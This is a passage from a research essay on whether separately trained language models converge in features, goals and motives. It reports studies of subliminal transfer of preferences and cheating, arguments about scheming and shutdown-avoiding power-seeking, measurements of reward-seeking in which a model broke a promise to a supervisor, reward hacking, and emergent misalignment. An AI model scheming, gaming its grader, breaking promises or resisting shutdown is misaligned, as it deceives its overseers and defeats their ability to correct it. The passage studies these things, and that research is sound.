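The data mattered much more for how often a model failed to refuse, explaining 49% of the variance in the average failure rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the seed of the safety training. The 49% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, so the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand. Models from the same pretraining run again agreed more closely.

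The pattern of failures identified a model's pretraining run among all 75 every time, and 50 randomly chosen requests were enough 98% of the time. This pattern is a kind of signature, although it identifies a whole run rather than a part of a network. It also complicates the idea of a residue, because some of these weaknesses recur reliably among models with the same base but would be missing from a catalogue of parts that recur across pretraining runs.

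Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found something similar for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They scored the resulting models on 32 biases and checked whether models with similar scores had the same base model or the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more distinct groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028.

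Both scores are low, so the groups overlap a lot, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. Unlike Chang and colleagues' experiment, this one can't separate the effect of a particular run from the effect of its data, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and data as well as in random choices.

### Subliminal learning

Models with a common base can also pass traits to each other through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In the original experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, to love some animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student then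 named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in this experiment the preference did not pass between models with different bases, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work out a version of the argument, which one can simplify as follows. Suppose that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. On some unrelated input, the teacher's outputs then change by about J·δ, where the matrix J contains the effect of each weight on each output. Training the student to match these outputs changes its weights, in one small step of size η, by

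Δ = η·Jᵀ·J·δ

The dot product of the two changes shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

δ·Δ = η·‖J·δ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, though it may move at right angles to it. For example, suppose the teacher's training raised one weight by 1 and another by 2, and an unrelated output equals the first weight minus the second, so that it fell by 1. To match this output, the student's training lowers the first weight and raises the second by equal amounts. The first weight moves away from the teacher's value, but the dot product of the student's direction, (−1, 1), and the teacher's change, (1, 2), is still positive, because −1·1 + 1·2 = 1.

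If the teacher learned its task in one small step, the student's step should therefore improve the student's performance on that task, or at least not harm it. But the argument holds only if both models have the same J. If their starting weights differ, the square becomes a product of two different quantities, and that product can be negative.

Real training takes many steps, and J changes as it proceeds. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using ten outputs for the digits and leaving three spare outputs untrained. A student with the same starting weights then learned to reproduce only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. Although it had never trained on a digit, it recognised 55% of them on average, compared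 with 10% for guessing. Its training steps were almost at right angles to those that would improve digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small part of each step that improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

In language models, the numbers might instead have a meaningful link to the animal. A model that loves cats might write more nines, for instance, because people say that cats have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights before making both teacher and student from it. Noise should weaken a link that the model had learned from text, but the preference changed 1.9 times as much with noise as without it in Gemma, and 1.3 times as much in Llama. This suggests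 that the numbers carry the preference at least partly through accidental connections in the weights, which a copy would share but a separately trained model might not.

### Transfer without shared starting weights

The argument from shared starting weights doesn't rule out transfer without them, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it can happen. They fine-tuned small base models to complete phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, and used these as teachers in the number experiment. They also trained control students on numbers from unbiased models. A run counted as successful if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any of the control students did.

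| Models | What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | the whole base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | the whole base model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | starting weights, but not data | 37% | 2.1 |
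| OLMo | data, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Every row had many more successful runs than chance would produce. Transfer also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo, but a complete copy worked far better than anything else. The medians in the other rows exaggerate the typical effect because they leave out the runs that failed. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

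Shared starting weights clearly helped in Pythia, but not in OLMo, where the median gain was 2.1 points with them and 2.5 without. The refusal study, which used OLMo models from the same collection, also found no benefit from sharing only the starting weights. The OLMo models were larger than most of the Pythia ones, and pretraining may change larger models so much that little of their starting weights remains. This is only a guess, because the models also differed in other ways.

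Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears with full fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

Tang and colleagues then tried another method, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Preferences again passed between different models, and complete copies had no consistent advantage. But these probabilities include those of animal names, so the teacher can pass on its preference directly. The researchers also tried a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens and excluded animal names. Almost none of the preference then passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, while some still passed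 between copies. Part of the transfer between different models may therefore depend on a shared vocabulary rather than on hidden similarity in their weights.

A student model can pick up a tendency to cheat from its teacher, as well as a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher towards cheating in a computer chess game by adding a direction to its activations. Students built from the same base model, and trained only on numbers the teacher generated, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

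However, a transferred preference may be less specific than it seems. When Amjith and colleagues instructed teachers to hate cats, the teachers' students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. These students seem to have acquired the concept of cats without the teacher's attitude. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson. Students of teachers that hated crimson named it as their favourite only 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of teachers that loved it.

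### Signatures within a family, and the question of ancestry

For models with the same base, a signature could work like one in FLIRT. An analyst would study the base model once, store the direction of each feature, and look for it in the same layer of every model made from that base. Reverse engineers use Makesig in much the same way on successive versions of a program. The main difference is that fine-tuning can slightly change nearly every weight, not just the equivalent of a few variant bytes. A signature for networks would therefore have to allow for small differences, and analysts would have to retest it after heavy fine-tuning and in the deepest layers.

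Such a signature could identify features the model inherited, but it would have no entry for anything fine-tuning added. To find additions, researchers compare a model with its base, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) do in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

Inheritance also makes it easy to mistake copying for convergence. If researchers find the same feature for deception in ten chat models that share a base model, pretraining may have produced the feature only once. All ten models could have it even if no other pretraining run ever produced it, so the matches are little evidence of convergence. The same caution applies to directions for misaligned behaviour in several fine-tuned versions of one model. To show convergence, researchers need models from separate pretraining runs, and they should count each run once, however many models came from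 it.

Researchers comparing models need to check where each model's weights came from rather than trust its label. Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models, which were supposed to have different starting weights, had the same ones, so they had to train new models for their comparison. If the weights are public, a fine-tuned copy is easy to recognise because most of its weights are still close to those of the base model. If the weights aren't public, a pattern of refusals might identify the base model, although Chang and colleagues showed this only for models that had received the same safety training.

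Models with different weights aren't necessarily independent either, because developers often train new models on text written by older ones. Tang and colleagues' results show that a preference can pass this way even between models with different architectures. A strict test of convergence would therefore also exclude pairs in which one model learned from the other's output, or both learned from a third model's.

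## Would a model's goals be among the parts that converge?

Separately trained language models could share concepts and some intermediate goals while having different final goals. Similarly, a jeweller, a burglar and an insurance assessor all know what a diamond is and would all find it useful to be able to open the safe, but the jeweller wants to sell the diamond, the burglar wants to steal it, and the assessor wants to value it. Two models might both have the concept of deception although only one has a motive to deceive. They might also both try to get access to more computers, for different purposes, because computers help with almost anything.

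Models converge where training constrains them, and it constrains their concepts much more tightly than their motives. A motive here is a disposition to pursue something, however modest. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, would count even a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code as a motive, if attributing it to a model helps predict the model's behaviour. A goal in the everyday sense is a motive that applies across many situations.

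### Why concepts can converge without motives

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that most of the concepts people use are ones that nearly any good learner would find. For example, a balloon holding a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, which collide so often that almost all information about their individual positions and speeds soon becomes useless for predicting anything outside the balloon. A few numbers, such as the temperature and pressure, stay useful, so a learner with limited memory does best to keep those, whatever its architecture.

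Wentworth expects the same of trees, cars and people. If that is right, the world determines many concepts, and a catalogue of them could work across models. The obscure features that Peng and colleagues found in two unrelated embedding models, such as the one for milkvetch, fit this idea well.

Training to predict text pushes models toward the same concepts, but not toward the same motives. A network without the concept of a diamond will make worse predictions about text on jewellers, so training pushes it to learn one, but wanting diamonds would not improve those predictions. In a chess program that looks for the move most likely to win, a programmer can change one sign and make it look for the move most likely to lose, without changing anything it has learned about forks and endgames.

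In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It is only a claim about what is possible, so training could still make some combinations far more common than others.

Language models are a slightly more complicated case, because text is full of people who want things, and a model has to represent their motives to predict what they will do. A base model can continue a story as the burglar or the assessor. So pretraining may well give every large model a similar stock of possible motives without determining which of them a particular chatbot will act on.

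### How many goals fit the same training?

Developers now train most leading language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward, usually depends only on what the model does, so two motives that lead to the same actions earn the same reward.

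Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a video game called CoinRun. They trained agents to jump over obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. Going right and getting the coin therefore earned the same reward throughout training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin around in even a few percent of the training levels made this mistake much rarer.

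The number of policies that fit the training doubles with each situation the training leaves out. Suppose a model has to choose between two actions in every situation. Training settles the choice in some situations, but k others never come up. Each of those k choices can go either way, so 2ᵏ policies fit the training equally well. That makes two policies with one unseen choice, as in CoinRun, and 1,048,576 with 20. Only one of those 1,048,576 does what the developers want every time.

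In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification and found it in many kinds of model. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. All 50 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy on pixelated pictures varied much more.

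McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) report an even starker case in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. On the usual test, the 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second, they scored between 0% and 66%.

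All 100 versions had the same pretrained base, so sharing a base doesn't guarantee agreement about situations that fine-tuning leaves open. In Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment, however, reordering the safety training hardly changed which harmful requests a model failed to refuse. Those requests were presumably much closer to the training data than the swapped sentences were. Neither experiment is really about motives, but both suggest that the seed matters most where the examples give the least guidance.

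In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) applied a counting argument to models' motives. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because doing so will help it gain power later. Many different goals could give a model this reason, since power helps with getting diamonds, winning at chess and much else. Only a narrow range of goals would make it behave well for the reasons its developers intended, so there are many more ways to be a schemer. Carlsmith gave the argument some weight but did not treat it as decisive, and put the probability of scheming in sufficiently capable models at about 25%.

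Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise at all. A picture of a handwritten digit can be given any of ten labels, so there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 10,000 new pictures, all compatible with any set of training examples. Hardly any of them are even roughly correct, so counting would lead us to expect a trained network to do no better than guessing. But simple networks get more than 98% right, because training is much more likely to find some solutions than others.

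I think this reply works against an argument that only counts policies, but it doesn't settle which motives training tends to produce. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the argument should count settings of the weights instead. Simple policies correspond to far more settings, which would explain why networks generalise. We don't yet know whether schemers or honest models correspond to more settings.

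A preference that is fairly weak for each choice can still be decisive overall. If training independently settles each of 20 unseen choices in favour of a simple rule with a probability of 0.99, all 20 follow the rule in 82% of runs. With even odds on each choice, this would happen in about one run in a million.

Redwood Research divides the matter into two components, which it compares to Bayesian updating. One is how strongly training reinforces the behaviour that a motive produces, and the other is how likely the motive was to begin with. For two motives A and B, one could write this as

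odds of A over B after training = odds before × (reinforcement of A / reinforcement of B)

If A and B lead to the same actions throughout training, the last factor is 1, and the prior odds determine the outcome. Those odds may depend on how simple each motive is to represent, or on how often characters in the pretraining text have that motive.

If training strongly favors some motives, they will recur across training runs whether or not they are the intended ones. If nearly every run of CoinRun produces an agent that goes right, then going right is a convergent part. The experiment shows that training left the goal open, but it doesn't show that different runs would produce different goals. Belrose and Pope's reply therefore makes a catalogue of motives more plausible, even if the motives in it turn out to be bad.

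### What decides between equally good goals

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals small agents learn when more than one would earn full reward. They trained each agent to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent trained on the red cross would have earned full reward by pursuing either anything red or any cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each and another 96 on two objects in succession, then let every agent choose between pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen.

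The agents could have behaved erratically, since nothing in their training told them how to choose. Instead, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B was

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some of their attraction to the first, and reversing the order of training could substantially change their final preferences.

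Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of objects, so they can't say how much a new seed would change an agent's preferences. But the patterns held across more than a hundred agents, and a model with only a few parameters could predict preferences from the training history, which would be hard if the seed determined most of them. These agents are tiny compared with a language model, and a preference for crosses is much simpler than a plan, but the results support the view that training fills the gaps in a regular way.

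Before reinforcement or fine-tuning begins, developers can also change which dispositions it is likely to produce. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model to give risky advice, using a prompt that placed it in a marked context. Some versions had first been trained on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in that context. Outside it, those versions misbehaved in 17% of a broad range of tests, compared with 41% for versions that had received the same prompt but not the documents. The same fine-tuning produced different dispositions because the models' earlier training differed. The result did not hold reliably for models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family, so we should not expect to predict such effects from earlier training alone.

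### Means that help with almost any goal

Models with unrelated goals might still pursue them in similar ways. Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone designed them not to. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. A model that has been switched off can't pursue its goal, whether that goal is curing a disease or playing chess.

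Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four states gets a random reward from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is the best plan three times out of four. With 99 other states to choose from, staying on is best 99 times out of 100.

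The theorem doesn't depend on a particular distribution. Its proof swaps the rewards between states and shows that for every assignment that favours switching off, at least three favour staying on. But the theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, an agent that always finds the best plan, and a symmetry between the options, so that the larger set contains something equivalent to the smaller one.

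It is also a counting argument, so Belrose and Pope's objection applies to it too. Developers don't pick a model's goals at random from all possible rewards. They may train the model to accept being switched off, and then the fact that most other goals would favour resisting is only weak evidence of what this model will do.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) argued in *Instrumental Divergence* that even random goals support less of Bostrom's list than one might think. Gallow used decision theory to work out which choices an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to make. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards the other items on the list, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself. Resources would help an agent if they gave it more choices later, but whether they do depends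 on its situation.

Training can also turn a means into a motive. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In new levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use. If many kinds of training make the same means useful, models trained separately could acquire the same motive this way, even if no developer rewarded it directly.

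Finding the means that models share would be of limited help to someone trying to read a model's goals from its features. A feature for "someone is about to switch me off" might recur in every capable model, and so might the ability to plan around it. Someone who found both would still not know what goal staying on would serve, or whether the model aims to stay on at all.

### Does reinforcement learning favour one motive?

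A more specific argument for convergence is that if some motive earns high reward in almost every task, reinforcement learning might produce it repeatedly, whatever the seed. The obvious candidate is a motive to obtain reward. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises a series of 2026 lectures in which Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training language models on human feedback, argued that current methods produce models with a motive to score highly.

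Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait can spread even though nobody rewards it. They use an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. If the trait depends only on the text of the question and answer, its average level changes by

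ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

which is positive when training tends to favour answers that have the trait. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and that a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of all others by 0.95. The share of answers that agree with the hint then rises from 20% to 24%, and the covariance is 0.04. The equation holds whether the trait caused the higher reward or merely accompanied it.

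In Soubki and colleagues' main experiment, a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion from "another person". Only correct answers earned reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The experiment used three seeds per condition. Because the models followed nearly all the wrong suggestions, the three runs in each of these conditions must have ended with much the same disposition.

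This is some of the most direct evidence that repeated runs of reinforcement learning can give the same result, but it covers only one simple habit, and all the runs started from copies of the same model. The starting point matters a lot. In a simulation, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait that never occurs at the start can't spread, however beneficial it would be. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motives, that a reward can only reinforce the ones a model tries out.

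The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this in a formula. In each batch of training, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to

π · Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and Ā is how much better than average those attempts score. If two behaviours pay equally well, but one occurs in 10% of attempts and the other in 1%, the first initially gains weight ten times as fast. The report compares predictions with the outcomes of 318 training runs, and finds that using both quantities works better than looking only at how common a behaviour is beforehand. Separate runs should therefore agree when they start with a similar mixture of behaviours, and a small initial difference could grow when they don't. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

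Training on varied tasks could let a general strategy overtake narrower ones that start out more common. Suppose a model could either learn a separate habit for each type of task or work out what the grader rewards every time, and each habit starts out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy. Suppose also that a strategy's log-weight grows by a fixed amount each time it succeeds, and that training is long enough for a strategy that always succeeds to gain 10. With one type of task, both strategies gain 10, so the habit stays 1,000 times as common. If the same amount of training is split evenly across ten types, each habit gains only 1, because it succeeds in a tenth of the tasks, while the general strategy still gains 10. The general strategy's odds against each habit improve by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100, so it ends up about eight times as common as each habit.

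These figures are made up, but *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model, in which enough variety can make up for a very low initial probability of reward-seeking. However, an assistant that wanted to do what its developers intend would also have a strategy that works in every kind of task. Variety therefore favours reward-seeking over that motive only where the rewarded behaviour differs from what the developers intend. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several organisations, gives a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

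### Testing a model's interest in its grader

Researchers can't detect reward-seeking just by watching a model do well, because a model that wants to help the user also does well when the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy of it on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, then

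gap = R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Teaching it only about the grader wouldn't have been enough, because a helpful model might infer, as models did in early tests, that users like whatever the grader likes.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained models to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, then tried to identify whom each model had been trained to please. This worked in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four types of task.

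They then applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the versions sided more with the grader as training went on, but how they resolved conflicts between users and the company's leadership changed little. This stability makes it unlikely that the later versions were simply better at learning from the documents.

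In a more worrying test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

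All four versions come from one run, however, so they show how a disposition developed once, not how often it would develop. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models from different companies, both trained to cheat on coding tests. The gap on one style of code widened in both models, from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The o3 result doesn't seem to hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. This might be because Olmo 3 probably went through far less reinforcement learning than o3. Bad incentives can still affect Olmo 3 models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models from the Olmo 3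 family consistently learned to cheat on programming tasks.

A model may also seek reward in some situations and not in others, which a catalogue would miss if it listed "seeks reward" as a property of the whole model. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the tasks that were easiest to cheat on. This version cheated eagerly on anything that looked like a test, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. It agreed to help when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

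The label also wouldn't identify the model's final goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally. A schemer would also try to please the grader, as a step towards something else. Redwood Research thinks that training might weed out schemers, because they need an extra piece of reasoning ("please the grader only as long as this serves my real goal") that never changes their behaviour in training. That is a reasonable guess, but Højmark and colleagues' test can't check it, because the test gives the same result whether a model wants high scores for their own sake or to avoid modification. Similarly, an analyst who finds the AES table in a program learns that the program encrypts something, but not on whose behalf.

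### Do different models have the same preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of many language models in *Utility Engineering*. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a number of lives, and summarised its choices by giving each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is then

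P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference in value is 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses A 84% of the time. More capable models made choices that fitted this formula better, and their values also resembled each other more.

Taken at face value, this is convergence of something close to motives. But part of the increase could come from noise. Small models often answer such questions inconsistently, which makes their estimated values unreliable, and two unreliable lists correlate poorly even if the underlying preferences agree. The observed correlation is roughly

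true correlation × √(reliability of the first list × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation were 0.8, two lists with a reliability of 0.5 would have a measured correlation of 0.4, and two with a reliability of 0.95 would have one of 0.76. The preferences would appear to converge although only the noise had changed. Chang and colleagues corrected their refusal rates for this kind of problem, and comparisons of preferences need the same correction.

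*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raised the more basic objection that a model's stated preferences can change with the format of the question, and that a forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it would express none if given the option. A model may also say that it prefers an outcome without being disposed to act on that preference.

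Other comparisons focus on the differences between models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put twelve leading models from several companies in situations where two reasonable values conflict, such as tact and frankness. The models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 of them. The researchers sought out difficult cases, so this figure doesn't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. Still, so many disagreements would be surprising if the models were converging on one set of motives.

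When models do share a preference, they may not have developed it independently. They are trained on many of the same web pages, and their developers reward similar politeness and caution. Some are also trained on text written by other models. Tang and colleagues found that this can pass on a preference, so one shared by ten companies' models could have a single origin.

Repeating the training under controlled conditions avoids some of these problems. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model several times on risky financial advice. Such training tends to cause emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour well beyond the topic of the training. The researchers varied how the learning rate rose and fell, hoping to find a version that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example, and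 the apparent differences between versions shrank as they asked the models more questions.

So the broad disposition was hard to avoid, at least by this method. But every version began as a copy of the same model and learned from the same examples by imitation rather than reinforcement. To find out whether motives converge, researchers would need to pretrain several models from different seeds, give each the same reinforcement learning, and then test them in situations where the possible motives lead to different actions, as Højmark and colleagues did with invented documents. Starting with the 75 base models from the refusal experiment would be cheap, although models with a billion parameters may be too small to have learned much about what a grader is.

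## Do misalignment and deception look the same inside different models?

Two models can do the same harmful thing for different reasons, so researchers have also looked inside misaligned models for something they have in common. Much of this work is on emergent misalignment, because researchers can produce it on demand. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security holes. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, and when a user asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

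### A direction for misalignment

Suppose that a fine-tuned model has one harmful and one harmless answer to each of N questions. Researchers run the answers through the model, record the activations at some layer, and average them over the words of each answer. If mᵢ is the average for the harmful answer to question i and aᵢ is the average for the harmless one, the misalignment direction is

v = (1/N) · Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ)

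If a layer had only two numbers, and they averaged (3, 2) for the harmful answers and (1, 2) for the harmless ones, v would be (2, 0). The second number cancels out because it is the same for both. Researchers usually scale v to a length of 1 and then test whether it affects behaviour. They can add a multiple of v to the model's activations, which is called steering, or remove the part of each activation h that lies along v by replacing h with h − (h·v)v. If v does affect behaviour, adding it should make the answers more harmful and removing it should make them less harmful.

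Anything else that differs between the two sets of answers also ends up in v. If the harmful answers are blunter, for instance, v is partly a direction for bluntness.

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues computed such directions for versions of a Qwen model they had fine-tuned on different data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so it looked as though misalignment might have one general direction.

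Li and colleagues then tried a wider range of training data on two models with 32 billion parameters each:

| Base model | Training data of the two versions | Mean similarity of their directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | bad medical advice; risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | bad medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | risky financial advice; insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice; unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
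| Qwen | bad medical advice; the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice; unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The unpopular tastes include a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which is harmless. Yet training on this data produced a direction closer to the one from bad medical advice than training on the same advice written as code did. The format of the training data seems to matter at least as much as its content. Changing the format also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

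Li and colleagues also tried removing directions from the version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code version raised it to 15.28%. If the two directions were unrelated, removing the second should have made little difference. Perhaps the insecure-code direction overlaps with something that keeps the medical model's answers harmless, or perhaps removing it disrupts the model more generally. Testing the removal of random directions would help distinguish between these explanations.

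Two misaligned models can have something in common even when their similarity is near zero. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, although their first coordinates are equal. A difference of averages combines everything that distinguishes two sets of answers, so the other differences can obscure a shared part.

Wang and colleagues looked for shared parts one at a time. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on some of its pretraining data. They then measured how much each feature's average activity rose after fine-tuning on bad data, and steered the model with each of the 1,000 most promising features. Ten had an especially strong effect. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned version they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment,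 and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment.

This feature came from an autoencoder trained only on pretraining data, so GPT-4o had presumably learned it from text about unpleasant people. Fine-tuning then made it more active. Finding the feature in a version of GPT-4o therefore tells an analyst very little, since the well-behaved version has it too. But its activity on ordinary questions differs between versions, and Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned versions from aligned ones by averaging that activity over 44 prompts.

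A misaligned model behaves worse on some prompts than on others. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the base model's activations. The further away a question was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only instructed to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment spreads easily to new topics but much less to new tasks. These models seem to have something narrower than a general motive to do harm.

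### The same attention heads

Two models might have similar directions but compute them with different parts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for these parts in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B they had fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They computed a misalignment direction for each version at layer 23. Then they replaced the output of one attention head in the original model with the same head's output from the fine-tuned version, and measured how far the original model's activations moved towards that direction.

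They did this for all 368 heads in the layers before that point and ranked them separately for each version. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. If each top five were chosen at random, the three lists would share about 0.001 heads on average (368 × (5/368)³).

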